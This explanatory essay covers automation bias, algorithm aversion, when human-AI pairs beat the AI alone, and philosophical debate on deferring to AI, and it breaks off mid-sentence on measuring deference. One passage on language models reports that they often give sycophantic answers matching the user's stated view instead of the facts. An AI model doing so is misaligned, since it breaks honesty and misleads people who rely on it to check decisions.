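# Automation bias and who gets heard in decisions made with AI

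## What automation bias is and how it was first measured

Automation bias is using an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Psychologists studying airline cockpits introduced the term in the 1990s, and researchers have since reported the bias among radiologists, missile crews and people who write with chatbots. It matters most where a person's job is to check a machine, because someone who only repeats the machine's output provides no check.

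The bias shows up as two kinds of error. A commission error is following a program's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, a program that flags dangerous doses and drug combinations displays a reduced dose for kidney disease, and the doctor prescribes it with a normal kidney test open on the same screen. An omission error is missing a problem because the program did not point it out, as when the patient's notes record a penicillin allergy, no warning appears, and the doctor prescribes penicillin. Researchers use the related term "complacency" for poor monitoring, in which people detect fewer faults when a system runs automatically than when they do the work by hand. A doctor who has stopped opening the notes after a year of sound warnings is complacent, even if no patient has been harmed.

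The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is better than the alternative. An example is a doctor who switches off a program's warnings after one false alarm, even though the program catches more dangerous drug combinations than any colleague does.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what a person does, whatever the cause. A radiologist over-relies on AI advice by following it when it is wrong, such as by dismissing a real tumour that the software scored as harmless. The radiologist under-relies by rejecting the advice when it is right, such as by dismissing a tumour that the software correctly marked. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

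Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, define automation bias as requiring evidence that contradicts the automated system. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if the flight instruments disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Someone with the right training must also have been able to recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort, and errors that come from an impossible workload are excluded. A bad outcome is therefore not enough to show that a past decision was biased, and anyone judging it also has to establish what else the person could have looked at and how much time they had.

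### When people trust the machine too little

Experiments provide evidence for algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced one cause of the aversion in five studies. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school and forecast how well real past students had done. Before making ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Some had first watched the model make 15 forecasts and seen the true result each time.

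The model beat the participants in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the student task and nearly twice as much in a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better on average, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model err lowered confidence in it, but seeing a human err lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to driving, where people think little of choosing a slow route themselves, but many stop trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake.

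### From the cockpit to the laboratory

Aviation was heavily automated by the 1990s, largely because investigators had blamed so many accidents on human error. Flight computers plotted fuel-efficient routes, detected faults and displayed instructions for dealing with them. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that this equipment was causing a new kind of error.

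In 1992, Mosier and others simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 percent of pilots with the automated checklist followed this advice, while 25 percent of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) then defined automation bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Most later work repeats this definition. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias* how they had pilots of "glass" cockpits, where screens replace most of the dials, fly simulated routes that contained opportunities for both omission and commission errors.

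Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one set of such flights, from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would confirm a real engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system displayed a false fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

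Flights like these could not show how much of the trouble came from the automation, because people overlook things on any long, dull task. To blame the aid for a missed event, researchers have to know how many people would have missed the same event without it.

### Skitka's comparison

Skitka made that comparison in the first of five studies in *Automation*, a final report to NASA Ames. Eighty undergraduates each flew a simplified simulation alone at a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, a task that never stopped and took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a red or blue button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, and a button whenever a gauge's needle entered its red zone. If they didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

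Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and displayed the action to take. The experimenter told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that every other instrument was always accurate. The students did two practice runs and then eight trials of a little over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all. The aid displayed nothing for six of the events, and for six others it displayed a directive that conflicted with the gauges or the map.

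Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, which makes the comparison fair. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did nothing, so pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing it.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
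| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, and students without it missed about 3 percent. Aviation Today gives the same percentages from the published version of the study. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, which does not fit the average of 2.44 and looks like a slip.) Ordinary inattention cannot explain a gap of that size, since the unaided students used the same joystick and gauges for the same hour or so.

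The wrong directives led to more errors. Only one student in the aided group followed none of the six, and nearly half followed five or six. Students without the aid received no directives, so there is no comparison group for this result. It shows how often students followed the aid over instruments they knew to be accurate, but not how many of those button presses were slips that a busy student might have made anyway.

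The aid still helped overall. On average, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events where it worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If all errors were equally serious, and students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. But errors are seldom equally serious. An aid that improves average performance can still do serious harm, for example if it speeds up a hundred routine actions but hides one engine fire.

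The least expected result was that the students underestimated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its directives were accurate, when the true figure for both was 94 percent. Three of the 40 described the aid as completely reliable, but even they estimated some errors when Skitka asked for numbers. So a belief that the aid was infallible does not explain why the students followed it without checking.

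This seems to conflict with the behavior of the business-school forecasters, who stopped using a good model after seeing it err. The difference probably comes from what each experiment required. Dietvorst and colleagues had people make one deliberate choice about whether to use a model. Skitka's students already had the aid in front of them and had to decide at every message whether to check the gauges, while also operating a joystick. People can have a low opinion of a system and still rely on it constantly, so surveying how much they trust an AI reveals little about how they use it.

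### Why people stop checking

Mosier and Skitka's preferred explanation is that people save effort. Checking takes effort each time and the aid is usually right, so people come to rely on its message instead of checking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, cite a randomised experiment that fits this account, in which 2,784 people did an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. They were also less likely to correct them when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI, which effort alone does not explain. In Skitka's study, the aided and unaided students reported trying equally hard, but the questions were about improving at the joystick and responding faster, not checking the aid's messages, so their answers are limited evidence against the effort account.

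A second possible explanation is divided attention: people with several tasks leave the monitoring to the machine and attend to the others. Skitka's results only partly support this. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but there was no significant difference. Jovchevski and colleagues also point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in work with no competing task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. A heavy workload may still make the bias worse.

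A third explanation is social. People make less noise cheering in a group than alone, and they feel less responsible for a task they share. Skitka suggests that a computer can take the place of the other group member. On the questionnaires, the more a student agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility", the more events that student missed (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and the more wrong directives the student followed (0.66). Students who believed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more of both kinds of error (0.44 and 0.59).

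These correlations are sizeable, but they come from 39 students who answered after the task was over. A student who had relied on the aid for an hour might well say afterwards that it had taken over responsibility, in which case the reliance would explain the answer rather than the other way round.

Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (correlation of −0.44) and missed fewer events (−0.35). Skitka's commentary describes the opposite result, with the students who thought the aid most reliable making the fewest errors, but the signs of the correlations indicate that distrust went with fewer errors. Distrust did not prevent errors altogether, since the group as a whole underrated the aid and still made them.

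Whether trust or effort matters more may depend on how easy it is to get the relevant information. In early experiments by Skitka's group, where all of it was in plain view, a belief that computers decide better than people strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the group concluded that vigilance and effort matter much more than such beliefs when information is harder to get.

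Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without looking at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person looks at that evidence and follows the system anyway. Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. Accuracy improved in 29 of those cases, and in the other 38 the expert abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one.

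Such experts may have been sensible to defer. A person who is unsure and has seen the system do well has good reason to defer, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who defers to a scoring system about an applicant with irregular income, despite knowing that the system has little data on such applicants. Their answer works when the person knew of a specific weakness. Otherwise, a single wrong deferral doesn't show that trust was excessive. Showing that requires a series of cases like the pathologists', in which switching to the AI's answer did harm more often than good.

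### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) combine most of these pieces into one model. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional process.

The model starts with a person's readiness to be complacent, which depends on the person's attitudes and on the system, above all on how reliable and consistent it has been. Whether that readiness turns into behaviour depends on the situation, including workload and competing tasks. When it does, the person pays less attention to the raw information, and may stop looking at the gauges or look at them without taking in what they show. This does no harm if the system is right. If it is wrong, the person either misses the problem (an omission error) or acts on the false advice (a commission error), so both kinds of error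 can have the same cause.

The model includes feedback from experience. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the habit gets stronger, a process psychologists call learned carelessness. When the person notices a failure, they trust the system less and start checking again, at least for a while. People are therefore least likely to check a very reliable system, and least prepared for its rare failures. The model also explains some differences between systems. Bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis, and greater when it doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case.

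The argument is weak where it links attention to commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey themselves found little evidence on whether people who follow wrong advice overlooked the contrary information or saw it and gave it too little weight. The remedy depends on which it is, because putting the gauge next to the message helps someone who never looked at the gauge much more than someone who looked and followed the advice anyway.

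### What changes with language models

Skitka's aid did one narrow job, and every message it displayed had an accurate gauge beside it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers almost any question, and for most questions the user has no comparable instrument to check the answer against. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies two features that separate these models' advice from that of earlier systems. The output comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it sounds the same in every field, including fields where the user has no procedure for checking it. A pharmacist who knows how to verify a dose has no such routine for checking an equally assured answer about a clause in a lease.

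Older work gives some reason to worry about the explanations. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Dzindolet and others in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Being told why the aid might err still raised their trust in it. The parallel is loose, because participants were given an explanation of the aid's mistakes rather than an argument for its answers, but their trust did rise for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

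Unlike a cockpit gauge, a language model can reply when a user objects to its answer. This helps when the reply leads to something the user can check independently, such as a document or a calculation. But the reply comes from the system in doubt, so it cannot serve as an independent check itself. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI systems often give "sycophantic" answers, which reflect the user's stated preferences rather than the facts. A model that changes its answer when the user objects may therefore only be matching the user's view, though it can also defend a mistake fluently.

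Omission errors are also harder to notice with language models. When Skitka's automated aid failed to announce an event, there was at least an empty space on the screen. A language model that leaves out the decisive consideration still produces a full page that looks complete. Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with the new tools, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Recent experiments with language models have begun to measure it.

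Skitka could count errors because she had fixed the right response to all 100 events in advance. People who make decisions with an AI seldom know the right response beforehand. They also often decide in groups, which may not prevent errors, since adding a second crew member in her next study did not reduce either kind. Any such decision raises two questions. Does a given person defer to the system more than its record and the other available evidence justify? And whose judgement counts when several people decide together and one of them disagrees with the AI?

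## Deciding how much weight an AI's judgement deserves

Following an AI's advice is a mistake only if a better option was available. When a system is very accurate, a person who accepts all its answers may be doing as well as anyone could in their position, and questioning every answer may make the results worse. Judging whether someone relies on an AI too much or too little requires knowing how often the AI is right, how often the person is right, whether they tend to be wrong on the same cases, and how much time and effort checking takes.

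### What a disagreement shows

Suppose an AI and a doctor each judge whether a scan shows a fracture. The AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent. Their errors are independent, so the doctor does no worse than usual on the scans that the AI gets wrong. On average, 100 scans divide up like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

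The doctor and the AI disagree on 26 scans, and the AI is right on 18 of those, or 69 percent. If the doctor always defers, 90 of the final answers are right. If the doctor never defers, 80 are right. Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 85 on average. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would get 98, missing only the two scans that both misread.

The doctor can therefore add at most eight correct answers, and only by overriding the AI. Suppose the doctor does so on ten scans. If the AI was wrong on six of them, the total number of correct answers rises from 90 to 92, but if it was wrong on only three, the total falls to 86. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never departs from an answer they share, the pair is more accurate than the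 AI alone only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overrides.

Because the AI is right in 18 disagreements and the doctor in only 8, the doctor has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to do better than always deferring. A doctor who overrides 60 percent of the AI's errors and 30 percent of its correct answers in these disagreements has a real ability to spot errors, but gains 4.8 correct answers and loses 5.4, so would do better by always deferring. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time, the doctor would have to be almost 25 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

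Overriding the AI only when sure can work if people are more accurate when they feel sure. If a doctor is right on 95 percent of the scans they feel sure about, and the AI is still right on 90 percent of those, the doctor is right in 68 percent of the cases where the two disagree. It also helps if the AI's stated confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AIs that were all 66 percent accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When that separation was better, people were more likely to outperform both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's.

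These numbers depend heavily on the AI and the doctor making errors independently. If the doctor also misread all ten of the scans that the AI misread, perhaps because the images were blurred, the AI would be right in every disagreement and the doctor could add nothing. The accuracy figures also have to come from cases similar to the one being decided. If the AI is right on only 70 percent of children's scans and the doctor is still right on 80 percent, the doctor is right in 63 percent of their disagreements about children, even though the AI is more accurate overall.

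### What a check is worth

Checking takes time, so it can improve accuracy and still not be worth doing. Suppose that 10 percent of an AI's answers are wrong, each error costs 1,000 dollars if nobody catches it, and a check catches 60 percent of errors. The check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × 1,000 = 60 dollars per answer, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. If the reviewer is paid 60 dollars an hour, a ten-minute check costs 10 dollars and is well worth doing, but a two-hour check costs 120 dollars, twice what it saves.

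This calculation assumes that the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If the reviewer does so for 5 percent of the correct answers, and those errors cost the same, the value of the check falls by 45 dollars per answer, to 15 dollars.

Checking the AI's answer is worth much more when the doctor disagrees with it. In the fracture example, the AI is wrong in 31 percent of disagreements but in less than 3 percent of agreements. With the same costs and 60 percent detection rate, a check is worth about 185 dollars after a disagreement and about 16 dollars after an agreement. The doctor can use this difference only by forming an opinion before seeing the AI's, which also takes time.

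The calculation supports the view that low scrutiny can be reasonable. If only 1 percent of answers are wrong, the same check is worth 6 dollars, and someone who skips it may be valuing their time correctly. In the opinion article *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein calls reduced checking an efficient response in many contexts, since verifying an answer can take longer than producing it. Stein worries more about users who lack the expertise to recognise an error. Their checks are worth almost nothing because they catch almost nothing, but at a 10 percent error rate, each unchecked answer still carries an expected loss of 100 dollars. The sensible choice may be to pay someone who can check the answers, or not to use the AI for that task.

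People often fail to check even when checking would take almost no effort and an error would be serious, so effort can't be the whole explanation. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message could have looked at the other indicators in seconds, though the danger of delay in a real fire may excuse some haste. In the early experiments by Skitka's group, people followed wrong recommendations even with all the information in plain view.

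The explanation that people skip checks that aren't worth the effort fits Skitka's students less well. They also had a joystick to operate, so checking the gauges took attention away from another task. But they thought the aid gave wrong directives three times as often as it did, which should have made checking seem three times as useful as it was. Most of them still followed wrong directives.

The pathologists in Rosbach's study made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, so they had already done the work that a check would require. Keeping a correct estimate would have taken no extra effort, yet most of their switches replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Misplaced confidence in the AI can explain those switches, but saving effort cannot. Checking little is reasonable when the error rate, the stakes, and the time and effort of checking justify it, but it isn't evidence that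 someone weighed any of these.

### When people override good advice

People can also lose accuracy by trusting a good system too little, and psychologists identified this problem long before they named automation bias. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all the studies.

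Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes override the formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for the injury. But people tend to see exceptions like this where there are none. Every patient and every applicant has something unusual about them, and most of it doesn't make the formula wrong. Campagner and colleagues write that, for overrides to be useful, a person has to find real broken legs more often than they invent exceptions.

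Many of Dietvorst's business-school forecasters failed to meet this standard, because they bet against the model without any special information about the students. Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people for numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise their answers. People who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved further toward it than people who believed the same advice came from other people. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among people who made forecasts for a living, who relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

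The two sets of findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants chose between the model and themselves, and those most averse to the model had seen it make mistakes. Logg's participants usually had no record of errors, and the alternative to the algorithm was another person. So people may trust an algorithm's judgement over a stranger's and still trust their own judgement over the algorithm's, which is a problem in jobs where an expert has the final say over a more accurate system.

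Campagner and colleagues' data from seven clinical studies illustrate this in medicine. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below gives the share of overrides in which the AI was wrong, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decisions | AI wrong when overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
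| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than those of the clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the clinicians improved with the AI's help, but they would have done better still by accepting all of its answers.

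Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts point to under-reliance. In the four studies where the AI was stronger, clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. They often overrode the AI, and it was usually right when they did. This accounts for most of the lost accuracy. The design may have encouraged under-reliance, since people tend to defend an answer they have committed to, and the AI in these four studies was simulated. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and others as evidence of the same tendency to discount correct AI advice.

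### How human-AI pairs compare with the AI alone

The clinical results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

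When the person was better than the AI at the task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair trailed it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast well because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI scored 73 percent both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55 percent on the reviews, and the two together scored 69 percent. On the birds, people scored 81 percent and the two together scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves on it.

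The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, and the loss it found varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023. That left open the possibility that the problem was fading as systems and interfaces improved.

Newer evidence suggests it has not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI. Their October 2026 update includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI helped people most when it outperformed them, and results were better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task.

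The estimate of 0.35 calls for caution. It rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself, and those that did may be unusual. The results also vary widely between experiments. People audited only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so errors by the AI agents may remain. The comparison is also demanding, because the baseline assumes that someone knows in advance whether the person or the AI would do better. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

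Staff will usually do better with an AI than without one, but that improvement could come from the AI rather than from human review. To find out whether review improves accuracy, an organisation has to compare the AI's unreviewed answers with the reviewed ones on the same cases. If the unreviewed answers are better, the reviewers are introducing more errors than they correct. The organisation may keep the reviewers for legal or ethical reasons, but it should not count on them for accuracy.

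### Whether an authority's judgement replaces one's own reasons

Philosophers have long debated how much weight a human expert's judgement deserves. They use the term "epistemic authority" for someone much better placed than oneself to know about a subject, as a virologist is on the spread of a virus. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons, a view called preemptionism. On this view, a patient who has read about a symptom online and then hears the doctor's diagnosis should believe the diagnosis because the doctor does, and should stop counting the reading for or against it.

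Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces the main argument for this view to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, copying its judgement lowers my error rate to the authority's, and mixing in my own opinion raises it again. In the fracture example, this holds for a doctor who can't tell which disagreements they are right about. That doctor is right 90 percent of the time by deferring and 85 percent by tossing a coin when the two disagree. The argument doesn't hold for a doctor who can tell, because that doctor could in principle be right 98 percent of the time.

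Zagzebski's critics hold that people should add an authority's judgement to their other reasons and give it a great deal of weight. Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's belief and a separate good reason support a conclusion better than the authority's belief does alone. In the fracture example, the doctor and the AI are right in 72 of the 74 cases where they agree, so the doctor can be 97 percent confident in those cases. When they disagree, the doctor should be only 69 percent confident in the AI's answer. A doctor who had replaced their own reasons with the AI's judgement would be 90 percent confident in both situations. They would give the same answers as a doctor who weighed the evidence and then always deferred, but they would not know which answers to check.

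Preemptionists reply that adding one's own reasons may count them twice, because the authority has probably considered them already. This objection is serious where the doctor and the AI look at the same image and notice the same shadow, since their agreement is then weaker evidence than the 97 percent suggests. It is much weaker where the person knows something the authority doesn't. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him 5,500 feet was enough, changed the route and flew off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed, but could not tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations and found them wrong or had never thought about them.

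Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption altogether. One of her objections is that people raised in communities with wildly irrational beliefs will choose their authorities by those beliefs. If they then discard all their own reasons, they have no way to discover the mistake. Jäger notes that the objection works only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make them one. If an authority must really know more, a cult leader doesn't qualify. This answers the objection in principle, but the follower still needs some independent reasons to find out whether the leader qualifies.

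Jäger and Dormandy both accept a compromise: replacing one's reasons can be sensible for someone who knows nothing about a question and has a highly reliable source. This fits the calculations best. A person who can't spot any of the AI's errors loses no accuracy by deferring completely, but a person with some ability to spot them should keep using that ability.

### Treating an AI as an authority

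Rico Hauswald extended the debate to AI in 2025. On the usual view, an authority knows or understands its subject, which requires having beliefs, and many philosophers deny that language models have any. Yet people consult these models much as they consult experts, so Hauswald proposes changing the definition. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) quotes his proposal, under which deferring to a language model means taking its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough to justify adopting the belief they suggest. The outputs must be reliably related to the truth, but the model doesn't need to believe anything.

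Mizrahi objects that language models may be "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense of producing statements without concern for whether they are true, and that they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. In the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". That is a good question when deciding how much weight to give an answer, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and the weight its readings deserve depends on its accuracy. Mizrahi's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, but it has more to do with who must answer for a decision than with how likely the advice is to be right.

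In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison between AI and experts against Boisseau's criticism. They argue that an AI can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Even if an AI can be an authority, its judgement need not replace the user's reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the case against preemption is stronger for AI than for people. A system with an impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. It also gives few outward signs of trouble, such as the hesitation that might make a patient doubt a doctor. And a system that returns only a verdict gives the user no reasons to put in place of the ones they gave up. (This last point applies less to language models, which do write out reasons.)

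Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, and to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's rule is usable, but its last exception, Meehl's broken leg, is the easiest to abuse, because a confident expert can nearly always think of something the AI might have missed. The clinicians in the four studies where the AI was stronger would probably have invoked it often, and they were wrong in most of their overrides. An organisation that adopts the rule should therefore record each exception and the reason for it, and later count how often the AI turned out to be wrong. If that share stays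 below half, the exceptions are making decisions less accurate and the organisation should narrow them.

### Where the standard gives out

All of this requires a right answer that someone can eventually establish. A judgement call has no such answer, because the evidence supports more than one defensible choice. Suppose a hospital committee has to spend a grant on either a new scanner or two more nurses, and an AI recommends the scanner. The AI may have forecast how many extra fractures the scanner would detect, and the committee can check how accurate similar forecasts have been. But no one could measure how often the AI is right about whether faster diagnosis matters more than nursing care.

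Developers sometimes score an AI against a panel of experts. A score of 90 percent means that the AI agreed with the panel's majority in 90 percent of cases. In some of the other cases, the AI's answer may be defensible even though the majority preferred another. Likewise, a person who overrides the AI to choose a defensible answer that the majority did not prefer has not made an error.

The argument for preemption fails here as well, because it depends on a track record of being right. Jäger distinguishes epistemic authority from practical authority, which is the standing to direct what others do. A fire chief usually has both, and has practical authority because of superior knowledge. If an AI forecasts well, its forecasts deserve weight, but it is still the committee's job to decide what the hospital should value.

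The committee can still handle a judgement call badly. If the members choose the scanner without reading the nurses' submission, they have used the AI's output in place of other evidence, even though the scanner was a defensible choice. Measuring accuracy cannot detect this, but comparing the members' preferences before and after they saw the recommendation might.

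## Measuring how far people defer

If a hospital committee votes for a scanner after an AI has recommended one, the members may have deferred to the AI, or they may have wanted a scanner all along. The vote is the same either way, so to find out which happened, someone has to estimate how the members would have voted without the recommendation. Measures of deference differ mainly in how they make this estimate, though the simplest measure doesn't include one.

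### Agreement and the two rates behind it

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. An organisation can often calculate it from existing records. Suppose a reviewer decides whether each of 150 insurance claims is valid, and the AI is right about 100 of them and wrong about 50.

| | Reviewer follows the AI | Reviewer rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
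| AI right (100 claims) | 70 | 30 |
| AI wrong (50 claims) | 30 | 20 |

The reviewer agrees with the AI on 100 of the 150 claims, or 67 percent. A perfect reviewer would have the same agreement rate, accepting the AI's 100 correct answers and rejecting its 50 wrong ones. The reviewer in the table makes 60 mistakes, ten more than someone who accepted every answer without reading the claim.

We can distinguish these people by how often they follow right advice and how often they resist wrong advice. The perfect reviewer scores 100 percent on both, and the one who accepts everything scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second. The reviewer in the table scores 70 percent on the first and 40 on the second. This reviewer therefore follows 60 percent of the wrong advice, almost as much as the 70 percent of right advice, and so has little ability to tell them apart. Half of the reviewer's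 mistakes come from following wrong advice and half from rejecting right advice. Urging the reviewer to be more sceptical would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

These two rates can still mislead, because they count a reviewer as following the AI even when the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. They also depend on how obvious the AI's errors in the test are. Almost anyone will reject a claim for a storm that hasn't happened yet, even if the AI approves it, so a test full of such errors makes reviewers look more vigilant than they are.

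*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people are more likely to follow wrong advice from an aid that is always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. A test in which a third of the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how often the same reviewer would accept a rare error at work.

### Correct answers that people give up

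Researchers can measure the AI's influence more directly by having people record an answer before they see the advice. They can then count how often someone abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice. A 2012 review by Goddard and others proposed this as a measure of automation bias and found rates of 6 to 11 percent across several medical disciplines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which reports the pathology experiment described earlier, found a rate of about 7 percent, with 38 correct estimates abandoned out of 560.

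That rate looks low partly because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where this error was impossible because the expert was already wrong or the AI was right. If, for example, only 100 of the 560 had combined a correct expert with a wrong AI, the experts would have given way in 38 percent of the cases where they could have made this error. An organisation that reports this measure should state both the rate across all estimates and the rate across cases where the error was possible.

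The timing of the first answer also matters. Rosbach and colleagues had each of the 28 experts judge 20 images alone, then showed them the same images with the AI's estimates two weeks later. The experts probably didn't remember their first estimates, so they had to judge each image afresh or rely on the AI. Saving effort may explain some of the switches after all. People also vary when they estimate the same thing twice, and a group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change came from this variation.

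Showing the advice right after someone answers avoids that problem, but people tend to defend an answer they have just given, so the result may understate deference in a workplace where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. Counting the correct answers that people abandon also misses under-reliance, which was the more common error in the four clinical studies where the AI outperformed the clinicians.

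### How far an estimate moves

For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

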